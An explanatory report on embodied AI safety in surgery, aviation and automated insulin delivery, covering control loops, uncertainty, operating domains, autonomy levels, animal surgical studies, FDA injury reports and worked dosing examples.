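# Embodied AI in medicine, caregiving and aviation: safety where uncertainty is normal

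## What is embodied AI, and what makes these settings uncertain?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine. Examples include a robot arm that feeds a person who cannot lift a spoon, an aircraft that finds the runway by camera and lands itself, and a drone that searches a collapsed building. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of vehicle, robotics and safety specialists, contrasts such systems with software that only recommends, classifies or automates digital work. By that definition, a medical AI program that reads X-rays is not embodied, but it would become part of an embodied system if its output controlled a motor that steers a needle.

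Medicine, caregiving and aviation are demanding settings for these machines because conditions vary and an error can injure someone within seconds. Patients differ in anatomy, people move furniture, and the wind shifts during an approach. Designers therefore have to treat unexpected conditions as part of normal operation.

### From sensor to movement

The feeding robot takes measurements with a camera and a force sensor in its wrist. Software turns these into an estimate, for example that the mouth is about 30 centimetres ahead, slightly to the left, and closed. A rule then selects the next action, such as waiting or bringing the spoon two centimetres closer. The motors carry it out, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again, often many times a second. Engineers call the rule a policy or control law, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*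 (2025) describes as a map from observed states to control actions. This is a closed loop, in which the machine measures the effect of its action and adjusts the next one without a person in between.

The policy's only information about the mouth is this estimate. If glare hides the lips and makes the estimate wrong, even the best possible policy will send the spoon to the wrong place.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 simulation experiment that gives some idea of how much each part of the loop contributes. Researchers removed one part at a time from a robot controlled by a language model. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average run grew from about 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of earlier steps, the system placed blocks correctly in two of four layouts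 instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block, then repeated the same unsuccessful placing motion. Four layouts are very few, but the failure is easy to understand, because a system with no memory of its last attempt makes the same estimate and takes the same action each time.

### Hand-designed controllers, learned policies and vision-language-action models

With a hand-designed controller, an engineer writes the policy. The simplest version makes the correction proportional to the error:

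correction = gain × (target − measurement)

An autopilot that holds altitude uses a more complex version of this. If the aircraft sinks 50 metres below its target, the controller commands a climb, and the command shrinks as the gap closes. Engineers can work out before the first flight whether the corrections will settle the aircraft at its target or overshoot further each time.

A learned policy comes from examples or from trial and error. The interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method, in which a person steers the robot through a task, such as spreading peanut butter, hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers train a model on the recordings instead of writing out the movements. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a worded instruction and outputs robot movements.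 Developers usually start with a network already trained on huge collections of images and text, then train it on robot recordings, so that one network can perform many tasks.

Learning helps where objects and positions vary. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared methods on a two-armed robot that had to select the right object. Conventional control software succeeded in 30% of attempts at the harder version of the task, while a general-purpose language model steering from camera images succeeded in 90%. The same model succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier version when it had to choose from ready-made motions. This is a company's test of one robot on one kind of task, so the exact gap is weak evidence. But with learning, engineers can no longer read the rule the robot follows. Li and colleagues note that networks running straight from sensor to movement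 are harder to interpret and need more testing after development.

Much deployed automation is still hand-designed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) excludes the large majority of working industrial robots from its survey of autonomy because they follow scripts or a remote operator. A typical one welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Surgical automation looks similar. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots among the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. The FDA recognised machine learning in two of them, where it helped with jobs such as moving the camera and matching scans to the patient's body.

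### Uncertainty that data can reduce, and uncertainty that it cannot

A surgical robot may encounter an artery whose course appears in none of its training recordings. Statisticians call the resulting uncertainty epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and recordings of more patients with that anatomy would reduce it. The patient may also cough during a cut. Designers could learn from a million recordings how often patients cough, but not when this patient will. This uncertainty is called aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the event itself.

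A standard calculation separates the two. Engineers train several models on different samples of the data and let each predict an outcome together with its own margin of error. Then:

total variance = average of the models' own variances + variance between their predictions

Suppose five models predict that a piece of tissue will move 4, 4, 5, 5 and 7 millimetres with the next breath. The variance between these predictions is 1.2. Each model also gives a standard deviation of 2 millimetres for breath-to-breath variation, which is a variance of 4, so the total variance is 5.2. More data should shrink the 1.2 towards zero but will not reduce the 4. However, if all five models were trained on the same narrow set of patients, their predictions can be very similar and still be wrong.

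Missing knowledge and unpredictable events call for different responses. When knowledge is missing, a machine can gather more data, ask a person or decline the task. When a patient might cough without warning, the machine can only allow a safety margin by approaching more slowly, gripping more softly or reacting faster. Sensors also affect which events are predictable. For example, a monitor that shows a muscle relaxant wearing off makes some sudden movements foreseeable.

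### Distribution shift and the operating domain

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tuned and those in which it now operates. In surgery, software trained to find a duct in healthy tissue may have to find one in scarred, inflamed tissue. In a home, the shift may be a new set of pans or a different duvet. Rivière and Denain give both as examples of changes that should not force an owner to retrain a robot. In flight, a landing system trained on dry runways may have to land on a snow-covered one.

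The machine's own equipment can also cause the shift. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on simulated 1080p images that fails on a real camera with only 800 by 600 pixels. In the October simulation that 新智元 covered, camera noise and a partly blocked lens lowered the scores of all four language models.

Designers respond by declaring an operating domain, the conditions for which the system is built and approved. For a bone-milling robot, these might include certain joints, a recent scan and a firmly fixed leg. For a feeding robot, they might include a seated, alert person and a short list of foods. For a landing system, they would cover runways, visibility and wind. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, adds in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning that the permitted range of one condition can depend on another. A crosswind that is acceptable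 on a dry runway may be too strong on a wet one. EASA also asks for a more detailed description of these conditions for the learned component, which guides how developers choose training data and monitor data in service.

Everything testers establish about a system depends on this boundary. According to the National Academies report, safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, succeed only if the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered. Some boundaries are much easier to write than others. It is easier to specify conditions for surgery on bone, which keeps its shape between the scan and the cut, than on soft tissue, which does not. A factory owner can arrange the building around the robot and keep it that way. A home, as Rivière and Denain observe, changes constantly, so no list of conditions will stay complete for long.

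### Why a wrong movement differs from a wrong answer

A surgical robot can't undo a cut to an artery or test the cut first on a copy of the patient. It can rehearse in simulation, but a simulation only estimates what real tissue will do. With text or software, by contrast, a user can delete a bad paragraph, and an engineer can test new software on a copy of the data and restore yesterday's version if it fails.

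Delay also changes the outcome in these settings, whereas a chatbot that takes ten seconds to answer is merely annoying. An airliner on final approach covers roughly 70 metres a second, so during a two-second pause it flies 140 metres on an old estimate. Delay is a particular difficulty for language models. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on using them to control robots, reports long gaps between commands and attributes them to slow thinking and limited internet speed.

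What the machine can do when something goes wrong also matters. A safe state is a condition that a machine can hold without causing harm, and for many robots it is standing still. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that Rivière and Denain describe, works in a zone without people and calls for human help when it cannot handle an item. The item stays where it is while the arm waits, which causes a delay of a few minutes.

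If a robot's gripper is holding a bleeding vessel closed, opening it restarts the bleeding, but locking it in place may tear the vessel if the patient moves. Whether to hold, yield or let go depends on the tissue at that moment, so no designer can fix a single safe response in advance. A fixed-wing aeroplane has even fewer options, because it needs airspeed to stay up and its only lasting safe state is on the ground, which may be an hour away. Runtime assurance allows a trusted backup controller to take over, but the backup must still fly the aeroplane. Some states are also safe only for a short time. A lifting machine can hold a frail person halfway out of bed for ten seconds without harm, but probably not for ten minutes.

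### Levels of autonomy

Both surgery and aviation use numbered levels to describe how much a machine does without a person. The surgical scale runs from 0 to 5, and *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists the name of each level. In aviation, EASA uses three main levels and divides each in two.

| Level | Surgical robots | Aviation AI under EASA's scheme |
|---|---|---|
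| 0 | No autonomy | No such level in the second issue |
| 1 | Robot assistance: the surgeon controls every movement | Assistance: the AI informs (1A) or helps with a choice (1B); the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Task autonomy: the robot performs a preprogrammed action | Human-AI teaming: the system can select and carry out actions; the person oversees and can override at any time |
| 3 | Conditional or supervised autonomy: the robot also plans for the individual patient, and the surgeon approves | Advanced automation: the system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or no person involved (3B) |
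| 4 | High-level autonomy, still under supervision | None |
| 5 | Full autonomy, with no surgeon in the loop | None |

The same autonomy level can mean very different things in surgery and aviation. A Level 1 surgical robot such as the da Vinci moves instruments inside a patient, copying the surgeon's hand movements, while a Level 1 aviation system moves nothing. The difference is greater at Level 3. Lee and colleagues assign that level to the TSolution One, a robot that plans the milling of a patient's bone and then does the milling. The surgeon approves the plan and supervises throughout, so the arrangement is closer to EASA's Level 2. Nobody supervises an aviation system at Level 3B. EASA (2026) has proposed extending its guidance to Level 3. The same draft adds a Level 0, according to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), for AI that analyses information in the background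 without interacting with a user. In surgery, Level 0 means no autonomy.

Surgeons also disagree about how to assign these levels. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the robot itself removes the tissue, even though it follows a programmed sequence. But Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot at Level 4 or 5. They counted 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3, and the FDA had not recognised machine learning in any of the Level 3 robots. A high level therefore does not imply a learned policy. It also does not measure danger, which Lee and colleagues say depends on the procedure.

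### General-purpose robot control in late 2026

General-purpose AI has recently become much better at controlling robots, but it remains unreliable. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid, with five practice runs per task before scoring. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and the runner-up in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry got into the washing machine.

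Results on real hardware are lower but rising fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground, which runs a robot leaderboard, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on another real-robot benchmark. Each success takes roughly 30 minutes and costs roughly $115. Playground calculates that the share would reach nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The higher figure is based on only three months of progress. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that purpose-built warehouse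 robots already exceed 99% reliability, in buildings where the operator controls nearly everything the robot will meet.

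## How well do robots operate on living tissue by themselves?

### What hospitals use

In hospitals, a surgical robot is usually a set of instruments that a surgeon steers from a console. Surgeons used one such robot, the da Vinci, in about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025, according to a company figure cited by Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*.

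Lee and colleagues made the latest count of surgical robots by level of autonomy, using the FDA's records up to December 2023. Of the 49 robots they found, seven do more than follow the surgeon's hand movements.

| Device | Level | What the machine does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera and points out anatomy during keyhole surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes preset movements that help a cardiologist steer instruments |
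| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet, following a map of the patient's prostate |
| TMINI | 2 | Compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand in knee surgery |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
| TSolution One | 3 | Plans and mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Tracks hair follicles and harvests them, adjusting for patient movement |

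The AquaBeam already removes soft tissue inside living patients without a surgeon holding the instrument. *Surgery 4.0* describes similar procedures in eye surgery, where lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence, and in radiosurgery, where a robot delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the head. In these procedures a clinician sets or approves the plan, and the tissue stays roughly in its planned position. Gallbladder surgery is different because every pull on the organ changes the shape of the tissue the surgeon wants to cut.

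### Suturing and clipping

The best-known early experiments used STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which stitches two ends of bowel together. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* describes a pig study in which STAR sutured more efficiently and consistently than surgeons using keyhole instruments or a robot. In 2022 it operated on a live pig through small incisions. But according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025), STAR needed specially marked tissue and a tightly controlled environment, and it followed a rigid plan. The marks were visible in near-infrared light, which let the robot track the bowel without having to recognise it.

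Members of the same Johns Hopkins group then built *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which works from ordinary camera images and splits the job between two learned policies. Every three seconds, the upper policy takes the five most recent images from the camera inside the body. It produces the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", a possible correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a flag that determines which of the two instructions goes to the lower policy. The lower policy combines that instruction with the camera images and generates about two seconds of instrument movement. Because the instructions are in plain language, a person can also correct the robot by speaking.

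*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which include more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. The people steering the robot deliberately started some demonstrations from bad positions and then recovered. Without such examples, a policy has nothing to imitate after it misses a grasp.

The robot has 17 tasks. It first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on one tube and cuts it, returning to a home position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats those eight tasks on the second tube. The tubes are normally the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery.

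SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that it had not seen in training. All eight organs were outside the animal's body. The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once until the upper policy redirects it to one. These corrections probably explain much of the result. If a robot had a 97% chance of completing each task and could not recover from a mistake, it would finish all 17 in about 60% of operations, and would finish eight operations in a row less than 2% of the time.

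*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper policy was 97% accurate at identifying the next task, 95% at judging whether a correction was necessary and 70% at choosing which correction to make. A poor correction did little harm because another instruction followed three seconds later. The robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon. For that comparison, the team modified the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue.

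SRT-H performed the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal, though ZME Science's headline called this "a full operation" and The Robot Report's headline called it a gallbladder removal. Before clipping, a surgeon has to clear away the tissue around the duct and artery until both are clearly visible. Hansen and colleagues report that people did this by hand for the training specimens, and that a third robot arm then held the organ still. After the cutting, someone still has to free the gallbladder from the liver. People also reloaded the clips and changed the instruments while SRT-H paused. Clipping took about four of the 56 minutes in the first of two complete gallbladder removals that surgeons performed on live pigs by remote control in 2026.

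How the tissue was selected matters even more than how much of the operation the robot performed. Hansen and colleagues discarded about 10% of specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. Surgeons can't exclude patients with such anatomy, in whom it is hardest to tell which tube to cut. Eight successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 30%, even on tissue this well prepared.

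Operating on living tissue adds the difficulties of bleeding and breathing. SRT-H coped with red dye that imitated blood, but it relies on small cameras mounted on its instruments, which real blood may damage. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) left SRT-H's predecessor out of a gallbladder test because blood or water can damage such cameras.

### A learned policy removes the appendix of live rabbits

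The most direct evidence on living tissue comes from a September 2026 study by Yee and colleagues. They let a learned policy remove the appendixes of live rabbits, including the final cut with an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts with electric current. To their knowledge, no learned policy had activated such an instrument in a living animal before.

A surgeon recorded the training demonstrations without the robot, operating on four live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. A small sensor unit on each instrument recorded its angle, depth and jaw opening. Of the 1,003 recordings, 849 passed the quality checks, for a total of 135 minutes. In each animal, the surgeon rehearsed the cut repeatedly without electric current and cut through the appendix only in the last recording. At most four of the 849 recordings therefore show current passing through tissue.

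Two general-purpose robot arms then held the instruments in four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their starting positions, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. The policy ran five times a second. The software switched on the current only after two consecutive requests above a threshold, and it also required closed jaws, an armed system and an operator's interlock.

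In three rabbits, the policy went from the first approach to the completed cut in 34, 17 and 15 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over the left arm in an awkward configuration, and a joint-limit monitor stopped the attempt before the policy acted on any tissue. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

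Yee and colleagues correctly attribute the fourth result to the controller, since the learned policy never ran, but a hospital would still count it as a failure of the system. The starting position mattered in the other animals too. In two of the three successes, only four of six starting measurements fell within the range of the demonstrations. The policy tolerated that much distribution shift, but three animals are too few to show how much more it would tolerate.

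A keyhole instrument pivots at the port where it enters the body, and if the robot lets the shaft drift sideways there, it will strain the abdominal wall. While the policy controlled the arms, this drift peaked at 0.84 mm, well below the system's 5 mm abort limit. Every reading above 5 mm that day came while a person was controlling the arms. This is encouraging, but the measurements cover only about 66 seconds of policy control across the three completed operations.

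### Why the surgeon had to supply the phase

The policy's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds, which is too short to show how far the operation has progressed. An instrument near the appendix might be about to grasp it or cut it. Yee and colleagues therefore gave the policy an extra input naming one of four phases: approach to grasp, lift, approach to cut, and cut.

A second network was supposed to identify the phase from the video. The live operations used a camera whose images differed from those in training. With that camera, the network's output matched the surgeon's choice of phase on only 24.6% of control steps, about what random guessing among four phases would achieve. In an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, the network had jumped to the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds, and its design did not let it return to an earlier one. For the live operations, the surgeon pressed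 a key to set each phase.

The study is therefore an example of shared autonomy, in which the surgeon decided when to move from lifting to cutting and the robot worked out the movements. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with the predictor's output cut successful approaches to the tissue from 81% to 25%, so a wrong phase harms performance far more than a slight loss of precision. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, says of earlier experiments that success in parts of an operation does not show that a robot can manage the operation or the patient by itself.

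### A better score on recordings, but less safe movement

Before using live animals, Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator. They measured how far each version's predicted movements differed from the surgeon's in recordings held back from training (its offline error). They also let each version steer simulated instruments for 16 episodes and counted a violation whenever an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry port.

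In one comparison, the researchers took the image-processing network, already trained on general images, and let further training change from zero to four of its final blocks of layers.

| Blocks retrained | Offline error (lower is better) | Episodes with a violation | Episodes reaching and gripping tissue safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
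| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Offline error improved with every step, while violations rose from 6% to 69%. With only 16 episodes per row, the middle figures are imprecise, but the rise from one violation to eleven is large. A developer who chose among these five by offline error would have picked the one with the most violations.

The likely explanation is that the offline test never checks what the policy does after its own mistake, because a surgeon has placed the instruments sensibly in every recorded image. When the policy steers in a closed loop, a small error takes the instrument to a position that few recordings show, where the next error may be larger. More retraining fits the recordings more closely and probably makes the policy more dependent on their details.

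Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The depth sensor used for the cadaver recordings lagged about a third of a second behind the angle sensors, and the researchers normally corrected for this. Without the correction, offline error improved from 0.148 to 0.138, but the robot lifted the appendix safely in only 19% of episodes, down from 81%.

Low violation counts can also mislead, because a robot that does nothing commits no violations. The version with no retrained blocks was the safest in the table, but its typical grasp depth on tissue was zero. A vision-language-action model built for medical robots also had few violations, but none of its 24 saved versions closed the robot's jaws on tissue. Yee and colleagues chose the version with one retrained block, accepting a 19% violation rate in simulation. No violations occurred in about 18 minutes on a real robot with a cadaver, or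 in the live rabbits, so the simulator may have been harsher than reality for this version.

Yee and colleagues also found that starting from a policy trained on cadavers lowered the offline error on live recordings when live data were scarce, but made almost no difference with the full set of live data. They conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they never ran a policy trained only on cadavers in a live animal. Their finding is still a reason to be cautious about expecting SRT-H's results to carry over to a living patient.

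### Humanoid robots under a surgeon's control

You can tell little about a robot's autonomy from its body. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) used a small commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs (*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*). A senior surgeon controlled the instruments from a console throughout, so this is Level 1 on the surgical scale, the same as the da Vinci. The plain robot arms in the rabbit experiment were much more autonomous.

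News coverage blurred whether the robots operated by themselves. Surgeons controlled them remotely, as Curl (2026) explains directly under the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*. A surgeon or surgical fellow was also in the room, assisting at the bedside.

The pig operations tested whether a general-purpose body can hold surgical tools well enough. The surgeon completed both removals without switching to conventional surgery, in 56 and 32 minutes of active control. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second, and the robot sometimes overheated. Some bile spilled and the liver bed bled in the second operation, which the surgeon managed with suction and cautery. No clip applier fitted the robot, so people clipped the duct and artery by hand, a step that SRT-H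 did by itself.

In a bench test, the humanoid's instrument tip strayed about 10 mm from an 80 mm circle, whereas clinical robots are accurate to about 1 mm. In a standard training exercise with pegs, surgeons needed 118 seconds on average with a da Vinci surgical robot, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held wristed instruments.

Remote control also leaves the patient dependent on software. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes another pig gallbladder operation, in which a veterinarian steered two ordinary robot arms after 18 minutes of practice. During 32.5 minutes of robotic work, the data on the arms' state stalled for 3.7 minutes, and the team had to restart the software. The researchers reasonably excluded this interval from their analysis of how smoothly the arms moved, but anyone judging safety would want to know about it first.

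### Tumours and bone

SRT-H can try again after missing a grasp, but a robot removing a tumour often can't correct a bad cut. A cut that strays into the tumour can leave cancer cells behind, and the surgeon may learn of it only from the pathology report hours or days later, when it is too late to correct it during the operation.

Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, tested a robot that removes tumours from artificial kidneys made of hydrogel and modelled on patients' scans. The robot photographs the visible surface with a depth camera, and a neural network infers where the tumour lies underneath, even after earlier cuts have deformed the kidney. The robot then updates its plan and cuts once a person has checked it. It removed eight tumours in a row with 77 cuts, without cutting into any of them. It aimed for a 6 mm margin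 of healthy tissue around each tumour, and the actual margin was off by 1.6 mm on average.

Surgeons leave tumour at the edge of the cut in about 5.5% of real partial kidney removals, according to figures that Kilmer and colleagues cite. A surgeon with that rate would get eight clean results in a row about 64% of the time, so the robot's eight clean results don't show that it is better. The robot also worked in easier conditions, on a bench with the kidney exposed and no other organs in the way. Earlier robots had done simpler versions of the task, such as peeling a rubber tumour out of a silicone pad.

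Bone keeps its shape, so if a camera tracks a few markers fixed to the thighbone, software can calculate the position of every other point in the bone, including hidden points. A plan made from an earlier scan then stays valid while the leg moves. No small set of markers can do this for a liver, because it changes shape. Bone's rigidity is largely why robots have milled it in patients for years under a surgeon's supervision. Some dental robots also drill the jaw for an implant by themselves, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*.

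These robots succeed by following a plan and have little ability to change it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, tried to add that ability. They trained a large vision-language model on recordings of 21 knee replacements so that it would issue commands to move, align and cut. A filter blocks commands in an unsafe order, such as a cut before the saw is aligned. Over seven trials on an artificial knee, the system averaged an 86% success rate on the six standard cuts. These trials are weaker evidence than the long clinical use of programmed milling, and a learned system is less useful when the plan rarely needs to change. It would be more useful if the tracking slipped or the bone turned out softer than the scan suggested, but the trials did not focus on either situation.

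### Injury reports from real operations

Experiments with animals and models don't show what happens in ordinary hospitals. The FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries from medical devices, including surgical robots. Some of the most serious recent reports concern an AI system that guides the surgeon but doesn't move any instruments itself.

Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) presents a Reuters investigation of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, its distributor, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. The system had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According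 to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position inside the patient's head.

In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after alleged damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and both sued. One lawsuit alleges the system was "arguably safer" before the AI was added. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it did not design or manufacture the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to the injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

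The rise from eight reports to at least 100 does not show whether problems became more common per operation, because the reports do not give the number of operations. Reports per year rose roughly ninefold. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would be unchanged, but it would have risen sharply if use stayed flat. Reporting habits can also change, for example when a lawsuit prompts other hospitals to report older cases. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident and none of another.

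Finding the cause is harder still, because it may be clear from a report only that the device was in use when the injury happened. The surgeon may have misread a correct display, the scan may have been misaligned with the patient's head before the operation began, or the learned software may have labelled the anatomy wrongly. Sinus surgeons can also injure an artery without using a navigation system. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but problems with software, algorithms or programming were mentioned in only about 115. The other reports may have nothing to do with AI, or the people who filed them may not have known whether AI played a part.

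Investigators would need the number of comparable operations with and without the AI, and a recording of what the system displayed at the moment of injury, to separate these explanations. The rabbit experiment had logs of this kind, which recorded who or what was steering at each moment, so Yee and colleagues could trace every reading above the 5 mm limit to human control. The FDA warns that its injury reports often lack detail and are not enough on their own to assign blame.

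## What is known from machines that dose drugs by themselves?

The evidence on autonomous surgery comes from a few animals and from injury reports that don't state how many operations were performed. Automated insulin delivery has a much larger record. Many thousands of people with diabetes wear a machine that measures their glucose and doses insulin day and night, with no clinician present. Boughton and Hovorka (2024), in *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*, describe this treatment as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin.

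An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers insulin, and software that connects the two. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or unconsciousness. The machine can't protect its user simply by giving less, because too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can kill.

### Mostly hand-designed control

Engineers wrote the dosing rule in most systems on sale. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative control, which extends the simple correction rule of an autopilot to three terms:

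insulin = a × (glucose − target) + b × (gap accumulated over time) + c × (speed at which glucose is changing)

Tandem's Control-IQ, CamDiab's CamAPS FX and Insulet's Omnipod 5 use model predictive control instead. Their software uses a set of equations to forecast glucose and chooses the dose with the best forecast.

Several systems also adapt to their user. Omnipod 5 recalculates its background dose at each pump change from recent daily totals, and CamAPS FX re-estimates how strongly the person responds to insulin. These systems update a few numbers in an equation that engineers wrote, so learning plays a much smaller part than in the surgical policies. Diabeloop's DBLG1 goes further. Boughton and Hovorka describe it as based on machine learning within a physiological framework. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of each dose comes from the learned part, because manufacturers keep the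 details proprietary, as *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* points out.

A fully learned controller has been tested only in a small trial. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot in which six adults used AIDANET, a small neural network that replaces a predictive controller, for a week. On past data, 99% of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of that controller's, and none differed when glucose was low. Because the network reproduces a rule that engineers had already designed, it is far easier to check than a policy with no existing rule to compare it against.

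### From glucose reading to dose

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood. The delay after a dose is longer, because injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. It keeps working for several hours, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

The software adjusts the insulin dose every five to ten minutes, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. A predictive controller forecasts glucose, allowing for slow absorption, insulin that is still active, the time of day and recent meals. Control-IQ can then raise, cut or block the background dose, and it can add a correction dose every hour if glucose is too high, according to *Intelligent Insulin vs. Artificial Intelligence for Type 1 Diabetes*. Most users still have to tell the system about their meals, because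 food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. Systems with this requirement are called hybrid closed loops.

An important limit on the dose is insulin on board, an estimate of how much earlier insulin has yet to act. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, tested a controller on 100 simulated patients with errors in both the sensor and the pump. The patients were at high risk of low glucose until the researchers added an insulin-on-board calculation and adjusted how cautiously the controller dosed. With both changes the risk was low, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of closed-loop insulin pumps, according to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*.

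### A sensor that reads 60 too high

Consider a simplified pump with a target of 120 mg/dL. One unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 40 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. Once an hour the pump calculates:

correction = (sensor reading − target) ÷ 40 − insulin still active

The user's true glucose is 120, and the background dose would hold it there, but the sensor reads 60 too high.

| Hours | True glucose | Sensor reading | Units the reading calls for | Units still active | Units given |
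|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 180 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 105 | 165 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 135 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The insulin-on-board limit blocks a second dose at one hour. Without the limit, the pump would dose again at one and two hours, and true glucose at three hours would be about 48 instead of 75.

However, the limit does not affect the first dose. True glucose still drops below 70, the usual threshold for a low, after about three hours and 20 minutes, when the sensor reads 130. A rule that suspends insulin before a predicted low would not help, because the prediction is based on the same wrong reading.

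Suppose the user takes a finger-prick test at two hours, which measures glucose independently of the sensor, and uses the result to correct the sensor. The pump now starts from a glucose level of 90, allows for the 0.75 units of insulin still active, and forecasts 60. If the background dose is 0.8 units an hour, stopping it for an hour keeps glucose from falling below about 72.

### Results in trials and everyday use

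Researchers usually measure success as time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 randomised trials with 901 participants. Automation raised time in range by 11.5 percentage points, or about 2 hours 45 minutes a day. The gain was 19.7 points at night and 8.5 during the day, probably because at night nobody is eating or exercising, and the person who would otherwise adjust the insulin is asleep.

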